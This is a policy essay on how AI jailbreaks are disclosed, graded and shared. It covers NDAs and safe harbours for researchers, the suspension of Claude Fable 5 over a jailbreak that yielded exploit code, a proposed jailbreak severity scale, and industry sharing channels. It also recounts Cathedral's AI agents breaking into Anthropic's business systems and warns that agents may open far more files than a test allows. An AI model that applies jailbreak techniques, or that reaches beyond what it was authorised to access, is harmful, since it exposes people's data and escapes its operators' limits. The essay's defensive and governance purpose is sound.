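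Anthropic accepts the case for deadlines when it reports flaws in other organisations' software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would shorten its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Jailbreaks are harder to fix than software flaws, so an AI developer could reasonably ask for longer than 45 days, but the NDA for Anthropic's biology bounty has no time limit.

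A strict NDA may also drive away the people a developer most wants to hear from. After OpenAI announced its biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the online forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would silence participants, who would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One user who said they were very interested in the subject thought the NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many skilled people stay away. But those who do haven't agreed to keep their findings secret, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers publish theirs on X.

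They propose a narrower NDA. It would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also report the flaw to governments and to any other developer whose models had it. Under these terms, the researcher could join Anthropic's bounty, warn the two rivals the same day, and eventually publish a general account even if one of the three never replied.

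Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks, so they have a personal interest in freer terms. Their proposal still seems right, because it keeps secret the material an attacker could use. The developer would mainly lose the ability to hide an embarrassing result.

### What a safe harbour would promise

A right to publish doesn't help much if researchers are afraid to look for flaws. A safe harbour is a promise, by contract or law, not to punish research done in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers followed an established disclosure policy. A developer might protect only researchers it liked, so they suggested letting independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies. They also wanted researchers to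 be able to appeal suspensions.

Longpre and 33 co-authors developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). In Longpre and Appel's summary, a developer would first publish rules of engagement for outsiders, then commit to taking no legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken those rules. They want reporting programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, so the programmes would also cover the researcher's jailbreak.

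In return, the researcher would have to follow the rules and report the flaw responsibly. Longpre and his co-authors designed a standard form for these reports. Researchers would use it to state which system they tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which policy it violates. For a harmful answer, they should also say how often it appears, for example in 40 of 50 attempts. Developers would let people submit the form anonymously and stay in contact during the repair, which a company email address doesn't allow. This would especially help researchers who don't yet trust the developer's promise. A central body would pass the reports on to other affected companies.

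Anthropic already offers a safe harbour for research on its computer systems. It promises in its bounty policy of May 2026 not to take legal action over research that follows the policy in good faith. It supports researchers' right to publish once it has given written confirmation, and says it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. But jailbreaks are out of scope, so someone who reports one can't be confident that the promise applies.

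Anthropic also decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, "in our sole determination". The proposal by Longpre and his co-authors would be fairer, because the company would need evidence that the researcher had broken a rule. Researchers can read the rules before they start, but they can't know how a company will judge their motives. The company would still be the first to interpret its own rules, so the appeals and independent bodies in the 2024 proposal would be valuable.

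Anthropic's safe harbour also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which weakens it for researchers whose main worry is that the law is unclear. A company's permission can help, since hacking law depends on whether the person had authorisation. But a company cannot bind public prosecutors or other companies whose systems the research involves, so only legislation could protect researchers from them as well.

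Bounty platforms can spread better terms by giving every company the same text. HackerOne's "Gold Standard Safe Harbor" treats good-faith security research as authorised and waives any terms of use that conflict with it. HackerOne lists Anthropic's former disclosure programme as having this protection. The entry for a separate AI safe harbour is blank for both that programme and the bounty that replaced it. This doesn't prove that Anthropic refused the AI terms, but researchers shouldn't assume that they apply.

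### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 Anthropic and Cathedral, a security start-up, disagreed over whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bounty. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Cathedral, which notified Anthropic, said the agents had taken less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

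Anthropic described a smaller breach. It confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said they had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It accused Cathedral of violating the bounty's rules by not disclosing all of its activity. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026).

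Both companies had reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells AI-driven security, so a dramatic break-in at a famous company is good advertising for it. Anthropic would prefer its customers to think the breach was minor.

If Anthropic's May rules still applied in October, Cathedral could exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it existed. It could not deliberately read stored communications or keep any data, and it had to report anything it accessed by accident. Whether Cathedral complied depends largely on what the agents did to "find paths" to Slack messages. It may have respected the limit if they stopped after establishing that a stolen login would open the messages, but not if they opened and copied them. The agents' logs would be better evidence of what happened than either company's statement.

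The May rules also forbid researchers from telling any third party about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report. If Cathedral gave the newspaper that draft without Anthropic's confirmation, it broke this rule, however carefully its agents had behaved.

It is less clear whether the systems were a permitted target. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that other companies own or operate, even under an Anthropic web address. Yet Yildirim describes the hack as part of the bounty programme, and Anthropic's reported complaint was about incomplete disclosure. Attackers often get in through a supplier, so a bounty that excludes suppliers will miss some of the most likely attacks. But Anthropic can't give anyone permission to attack a supplier's computers, and its safe harbour wouldn't stop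 the supplier from suing.

AI agents also make it harder to limit a test to what is strictly necessary. A person who comes across a folder of salaries can stop immediately, but an agent may open hundreds of files before anyone reads its log, and the operator could then call each one an accident. Rules for tests with agents should specify in advance where an agent must stop, require complete logs, and hold the operator responsible for everything the agent opens.

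Under its own policy, Anthropic judges whether Cathedral acted in good faith, even though Cathedral embarrassed it. A neutral reviewer with access to both sides' logs would be more credible. OpenAI announced its partnership with Cathedral on 2 November, a week after the dispute became public. A company and the testers it invites can agree on targets and limits before the test begins, but someone who finds a jailbreak without an invitation has to rely on whatever terms the company has already published.

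## How is the seriousness of a finding judged, and by whom?

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and had no common scale for comparing their views.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos, the less restricted version, only to selected partners for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

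Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and has invested in the company, took the finding to the government. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials on 11 June. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the finding had alarmed the Commerce Department. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a slightly different account. It also mentions researchers at several other companies, and says the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

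The department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred every foreign national from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said this was the first time the United States was known to have used export controls in this way. In a statement that evening, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026)), Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

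Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It later tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, supported Anthropic's view.

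This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. Fable had been on sale for only two days when Amazon reported its concerns, and a longer search might have produced results that the other models could not match. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

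AISI, the British testing institute, had also reported results that sound worse. Its red team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on 9 June that the institute had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. In two more days, it extended the jailbreak so that Fable would sometimes carry out several malicious steps as an agent. Yet in its 30 June account, Anthropic placed every reported jailbreak of Fable in its mildest category. Anthropic sets its filters to block many harmless requests close to dangerous ones, and it says the reported jailbreaks reached only this "safety margin" or slightly beyond. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's description, unless AISI and Anthropic meant different things by "malicious".

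The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. The White House's executive order of 2 June had not required such approval.

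### Why severity has to come first

If a jailbreak makes a model explain a software bug that every security scanner already detects, the developer can wait for its next regular update to fix it, nobody else needs an urgent warning, and the researcher can publish fairly soon. If a jailbreak lets an unskilled person shut down a hospital's network, the developer should add a filter the same day, even a crude one. Governments and rival developers need to know, and the prompts should stay secret. People who disagree about how serious a jailbreak is will therefore also disagree about how quickly to fix it, whom to warn, and what to publish.

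Treating every jailbreak as an emergency would disrupt legitimate use. Anthropic acknowledges that its new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. There will also always be more jailbreaks. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt attack. That April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours. If a government withdrew every model that could be jailbroken, there would soon be none left on the market.

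CNAS wants the response to match the risk. The mildest response it lists is to patch the jailbreak, and stronger ones include checking users' identities and cutting off public access. In June the Commerce Department went almost directly to the strongest responses, before anyone had publicly established how much the jailbreak helped an attacker.

### What computer security learned from CVSS

For about two decades, computer security has had a common scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The usual "base" score reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw, how hard it is to exploit, and how much damage it could do. The formula is public, so anyone can check a company's score. But the base score doesn't reflect whether criminals are using the flaw or whether the vulnerable machine is connected to the internet. Resilient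 Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is about as effective as choosing at random. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision process that considers such circumstances.

Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, ranking flaws this way can give a company the same reduction in risk for about an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build because the system learns from records of real attacks, and jailbreaks mostly happen in private conversations that only the developer can see.

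The most useful part of CVSS for AI may be its public formula, because a company and an outsider who reach different scores can see which part of the assessment they disagree about.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four axes. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies also plan a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

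| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Results that public tools or weaker models already give | Expert-level results, or a big saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
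| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that produces a hundred supposed vulnerabilities, of which only three are real, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker needs an expert to pick out the real ones. A technique that only an experienced jailbreaker could operate scores low on ease of weaponization, even if its results would impress a professional hacker.

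The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale if each extra point multiplies the danger by a similar amount. But adding points can't account for a jailbreak that adds no danger, so the draft has a separate rule that a capability gain of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

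A simple sum can still rank the more urgent finding lower. Suppose each axis ran from 0 to 4 and all four counted equally. A jailbreak that helped attackers slightly with many tasks, took no effort and was widely known would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A jailbreak that uncovered one devastating flaw in the software behind most banks, but was laborious and secret, would score only 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, even though most people would want the developer to deal with it first.

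Anthropic lets assessors use their judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, as in the banking example, because the developer can't block the jailbreak quickly, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed flaw. This rule prevents a developer from arguing a high result down at the end, but the developer can still give low scores on the axes at the start, which takes most of the judgement.

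The draft also says little about what should happen at each level. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A useful standard would also set deadlines for less severe levels, where a quick fix could still prevent such an attack.

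### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that very many programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and made it discover Log4Shell, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into servers around the world that no defender knew about. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak's capability gain would be high. The assessor would then score the other axes and could raise the final level because the flaw was so severe.

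If somebody jailbreaks a current model and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

By this reasoning, Anthropic was largely right about Fable. If eight other models could write the same demonstration, Amazon's jailbreak provided little or no capability gain and belongs at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic drafted the scale after making that argument, so it is unsurprising that the scale supports it. The principle is still sensible, because withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another. But the rating depends heavily on which other tools an assessor counts.

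### A baseline that moves

An assessor could compare a jailbroken model with tools that anyone can use without a jailbreak, or with everything an attacker could obtain, including rival models that are easy to break. With the broader comparison, the weakest model on the market would make jailbreaks of all the others look less serious. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of breaking each model, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, could at least show how easily an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The draft should state which comparison applies. The narrower one seems better for judging how quickly a developer must act, because a developer shouldn't get credit for its competitors' poor safeguards.

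Comparing each model only with the latest public tools can also hide gradual progress. Suppose each new generation of models makes an attacker 30% more productive than the last. An assessor might give each generation's jailbreaks a low score, yet after five generations the attacker would be about 3.7 times as productive (1.3^5). A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, would reveal the growth. But assessors using it would soon rate almost every jailbreak as severe, and developers could no longer use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

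The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). One answer would be to publish two scores, one using current tools as the baseline to set the priority for repairs, and one using a fixed date to track how the overall danger is growing.

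Every score also needs a date, since discoverability can change overnight. A secret technique scores zero for discoverability, but the score rises to the maximum as soon as somebody posts the technique online. The zero is reasonable as long as only one trustworthy person knows the technique and nobody else will find it independently. A developer could also help to keep the score low by making researchers sign an NDA. It is safer to assume that if one outsider has found a jailbreak in a few days, others can too.

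### Other ways to score a jailbreak

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. An industry-wide system would make it easier to compare jailbreaks of different members' models. No single company would control the wording, but the system would still belong to companies whose products it rates.

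CNAS proposed four axes in June, before Anthropic published its draft. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match the draft's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, but one would have helped in Fable's case. AISI's jailbreak produced single answers within hours but only sometimes worked over several steps, and using a model to break into a network usually takes many steps in a row.

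Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, scores a jailbreak by how many developers and models it affects, how many harmful subjects it works on, and how complete the answers are. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models therefore scores higher than one that works on a single model, which suits a programme that has to decide whom to warn. The more widespread jailbreak could score lower on Anthropic's scale if each of the five companies counted the other four models among the tools that attackers already have.

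None of these systems fully accounts for how a business uses a model. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking a model that can change a company's live systems, even if the jailbreak is the same. A fraudster who tricks the furniture shop's assistant can steal money but gets no help with hacking, so a cyber severity scale would rate the flaw as unimportant or leave it out. The shop has to judge the flaw by its own likely losses. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this work, as they did with CVSS.

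### Would a cyber scale work for biology?

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, and several of its rules would give poor results for biological weapons. To rate capability gain, Anthropic asks whether the output helps experts "and not only novices". This is reasonable for hacking, because novices can already download plenty of attack tools. In biology, much of the worry is that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to require a specialist. There are far more untrained people than specialists, so a jailbreak that helped only novices might be the most dangerous kind, but the cyber rule would rate it lower.

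Breadth is also a misleading measure of seriousness. A hacking technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth because it usually does limited damage. A jailbreak that gave reliable instructions for a single highly contagious pathogen would be just as narrow, but it could cause a catastrophe.

Capability gain is also harder to measure in biology than in software. An assessor can run a scanner to see whether it finds the same software flaw, but nobody can safely test a recipe for a weapon by following it, and some of the knowledge needed for a comparison is secret. The final score would therefore depend much more on expert opinion, and experts would have fewer ways to settle disagreements.

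Assessors may raise a level, which could correct some of these errors. But if they had to do so for nearly every serious biological jailbreak, the formula would be useless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want developers to cooperate on similar ones for other catastrophic risks. They suggest that developers draw on existing standards where there are any, such as BioTIER in biology. A biological scale could keep discoverability and ease of use, but it should score help to novices and help to experts separately, and count one complete route to a weapon as severe by itself.

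### Who should do the grading?

At present the developer usually grades the seriousness of a jailbreak of its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies often use criteria that outsiders can't see, and that a flaw one developer considers critical might barely interest another. Developers also like to boast that their models have withstood outside red-teaming, which gives them a reason to understate a successful attack. In bounty programmes, a low grade may also save them money, since the grade can determine whether the researcher gets paid.

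Outsiders also have an incentive to overstate how serious a finding is. A researcher may earn more from a higher grade, and a security company gets more attention from a frightening result, so the finder's grade isn't enough on its own.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal the grade a developer gives a jailbreak. Each developer would first publish its criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could then ask for an independent expert to assess the jailbreak against the same criteria. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and would have to include such decisions in published statistics. If a developer overruled the expert in nine out of twelve appeals, for example, its customers would have good reason to distrust its other grades.

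This would be a clear improvement, and it wouldn't require the developer to publish the jailbreak. But the developer would still have the final say, and statistics would be of little use for a developer with only two or three appeals a year. The expert would also need access to the exact version of the model and, in some cases, to very dangerous answers. Somebody other than the developer should choose the expert, for the same reason that companies shouldn't pick their own auditors. An appeal might take weeks, so the developer should act on the higher of the disputed grades until the appeal is over.

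CNAS would have the government judge how serious a finding is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive new reports, reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. They could use classified information, and no developer could overrule them. If they had done this in June, they would have tested whether other models could produce the same results as Fable before anyone decided on export controls. But officials can also come under pressure to exaggerate or play down a flaw, especially when the government is already in a dispute with the developer. A government assessment would be more credible if the agencies published their criteria and gave the company their reasons, neither of which Anthropic received with the letter of 12 June.

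The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that companies shouldn't own the scale that rates their products, and prefers that an organisation with broader membership maintain it. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author has an interest in this recommendation, as a founding member of that project alongside people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Still, a body of this kind could at least stop a developer from rewriting the scale after a bad result.

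A neutral scale and an independent appeal would help developers as well as researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic needed someone the government trusted to confirm that other models could do the same thing. It had to spend more than two weeks gathering that evidence and negotiating while its best models were unavailable to most customers.

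## How do findings reach other organisations with the same weakness?

Suppose the attack that obtained false refunds from the furniture shop's assistant also works on two rival developers' models. Thousands of businesses run assistants on one of the three models. They can't do anything about the flaw until somebody tells them, and nobody is currently responsible for doing so.

The shop learns of the attack first, from its own testers. It lowers its refund limit the same day and reports the attack to the model's developer. The attack works in only 3% of attempts, so the developer may need weeks to confirm it. If the developer adds a filter on its own servers, every business that rents the model gets the protection at once. Most of them never learn of the flaw, so they don't check old refunds for fraud.

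The second developer may get a private warning because it belongs to the same industry body as the first. The third isn't a member, and will probably find out only if the testers contact that developer, somebody publishes the attack, or fraudsters start using it. The testers' contract with the shop may forbid them to tell anyone else.

Some businesses may never learn that they share a weakness found elsewhere. One might run its own downloaded copy of an open model, which the developer can't repair remotely. Another might have bought its assistant from a software supplier without knowing which model it uses. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a report.

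*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) describes a July 2022 workshop for AI testers, security specialists, lawyers and officials. It reports that organisations that found an AI flaw rarely told their peers, suppliers or users, and had no trusted forum for doing so in confidence. Developers can then release models with flaws that others have already fixed, as Google later did with a data-extraction flaw that OpenAI had patched.

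### A jailbreak that worked on eight services

Early in 2025, David Kuzsmar reported a jailbreak that worked on eight companies' AI services with almost the same wording. Jacob Liddle reported another that worked on seven of them. Both sent their reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records when companies were told about the jailbreaks. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. The first five companies therefore had 50 days to respond before publication, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service but does not list Microsoft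 among the companies notified.

The record includes a reply only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC wrote in its summary that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but in its entries for the other six it reported receiving no statement. A business choosing between these models couldn't tell from the note which were still vulnerable.

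CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks low severity on their own, which may explain the limited response. Still, at least seven companies heard about the problem before the public did, which is better than the shop's testers could expect if they told only one developer. But the list of notified companies includes only the makers of the models. Any business that had built a product on one of those models had to come across the public note to learn of the problem.

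### Why rivals hold back

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

One reason companies may not share findings is that the company that found the flaw pays for the sharing and its rivals benefit. Suppose a developer spends $100,000 in staff and legal time preparing a finding for a rival, and the rival saves $400,000 by fixing the flaw early. Together the two companies are $300,000 better off, but the developer is $100,000 worse off. If the rival's safer product also takes $250,000 of business from the developer, sharing costs the developer $350,000.

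A useful report may also reveal trade secrets. A developer may have to describe how a filter works in order to explain how an attack got past it. If a developer warns that its model has become dangerously good at biology, competitors learn something about a product that may not be on sale yet.

Lawyers also worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Companies that meet to discuss jailbreaks could end up discussing release dates or which customers to refuse. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, since technical details of an attack reveal little about prices. That should reassure companies that exchange hacking techniques. It is less clear whether the statement covers a jailbreak that produces biological advice, and it wouldn't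 cover a joint decision to delay a model.

The other worry is liability, because a report to a rival adds to the written evidence a plaintiff could use and makes the recipient aware of the flaw. A company that can't fix a problem quickly may prefer not to receive the warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that companies will share less if sharing a finding triggers a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum's members would welcome lighter reporting duties anyway, but the argument is reasonable for minor flaws and near misses. A law could address this by stating that telling a rival neither creates nor removes a duty to report.

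### Why they share anyway

A developer that expects to receive findings in return may benefit from sharing its own. If two developers each send the other one finding a year, then on the first set of figures each gains $400,000 and spends $100,000. A developer that cheated by accepting a report and sending nothing would keep the full $400,000 that year, but the other would then stop cooperating.

Let *b* be the benefit of receiving a report, *g* the net gain from a fair exchange, and *p* the chance that the arrangement survives to the next year. Cooperating is worth *g*/(1 − *p*) over time, so it pays when *g*/(1 − *p*) is at least *b*. If *b* is $400,000 and *g* is $300,000, *p* must be at least 25%. If sharing costs each company $250,000 in lost business, *g* falls to $50,000 and *p* must be at least 87.5%. Fierce competitors therefore need to be much more confident that the exchange will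 last.

Reciprocal sharing works badly when one partner has many more findings to contribute than the other. A developer with an excellent red team might send ten findings a year and receive two. If each report sent costs it $100,000 and each one received is worth $400,000, it would lose $200,000 a year. Developers with stronger red teams therefore have less reason to join.

A developer may share a finding even if it gets nothing in return, because a rival's failure can hurt it too. If someone uses one company's model in a terrible attack, customers may distrust every model and governments may restrict them all. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, no developer could safely assume that the US government's alarm would be limited to one company. If an unfixed flaw in a rival's model has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that would cost the developer $30 million, the expected loss is $300,000.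 That loss alone justifies spending $100,000 on a warning, but not $350,000.

This suggests that companies will share findings more readily when a flaw could cause a catastrophe than when it only makes a rival's product worse. The furniture shop's refund problem is of the second kind.

A finding can also be useful to a company that doesn't have the same flaw. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers can revise their safety policies when they hear about new risks or abilities elsewhere. For example, a developer that hears a rival's model has unexpectedly become good at planning laboratory work knows to test its own next model for that ability.

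### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Several channels exist or are being built. They differ mainly in who can use them and whether outsiders can see the results.

| Channel | Who can contribute | What it carries | Who sees it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | Members | The Forum reports successful sharing but gives no counts |
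| CERT/CC | Anyone | Security flaws in any company's products | Affected companies, then the public | Public notes, including the one on the 2025 jailbreaks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone | Attacks on AI systems | Other organisations receive incident reports; the catalogue of attack methods is public | A public catalogue |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm that the news media have reported | The public | More than 1,000 incidents |
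| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Anyone | Failures of security, ethics or performance | The public | A public catalogue |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Organisations that use or build AI | Security incidents and near misses | The exchange and affected organisations; general lessons could become public | None yet, as it was a draft in August 2026 |

The Frontier Model Forum's channel is the only one designed for rival developers to exchange working jailbreaks. The Forum began cautiously, by alerting researchers at its member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had already published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share more, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

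The agreement addresses some of the lawyers' worries. It covers only serious risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Recipients may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For instance, a company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival in its own red-team exercises, but not in advertising against that rival. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

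It is hard to judge how well this works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither account gives the number of reports exchanged or describes a flaw that a company fixed because a rival had warned it.

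The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said that details of the agreement's use were unclear, and later updates did little to clarify them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent to which the agreement is used made public. The Forum could publish the number of reports sent and the median time to a fix without revealing any attack. Those figures would also show whether a few companies send most of the reports.

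The bigger weakness is the Forum's limited membership. Its members run only five of the eight services that Kuzsmar's jailbreak affected. DeepSeek, Mistral and the maker of Grok aren't members. Grok was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's comparison, so one of the developers that most need these warnings isn't entitled to them. The Forum plans to try sharing with other advanced AI companies, which would help. But the shop and its testers still couldn't use the channel, and the shop would depend on its developer to pass warnings on.

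### Public coordinators and databases

Anyone who finds a flaw can report it to CERT/CC through an online form, under a pseudonym if they like. CERT/CC contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on repairs and a publication date, and then publishes a note. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* warns that CERT/CC gives companies the reporter's contact details unless the reporter objects. Reporters who open an account can follow the case and help with it.

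CERT/CC's long experience is valuable, and its parent institute has set up a team for attacks on AI systems, as Lucariello (2023) reported in *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team*. Participants in the 2022 workshop thought existing procedures for software flaws were probably broad enough for many AI flaws and saw no need for a separate set.

CERT/CC can't order a company to reply, as the 2025 case shows. CERT/CC also depends on sponsorship from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which has now built its own reporting platform. CISA requires reports submitted to it after 17 November 2026 to go through that platform. This adds another reporting form for researchers who want both bodies to act.

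Red teams can consult three databases for ideas about what to test. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems in ATLAS. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that has already reached the news, and AVID lists failures that users submit. The databases are much less useful for urgent warnings, because a developer would have to notice the entry and recognise its own model's weakness in it. The AI Incident Database also doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

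### An exchange for incidents and near misses

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that formed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

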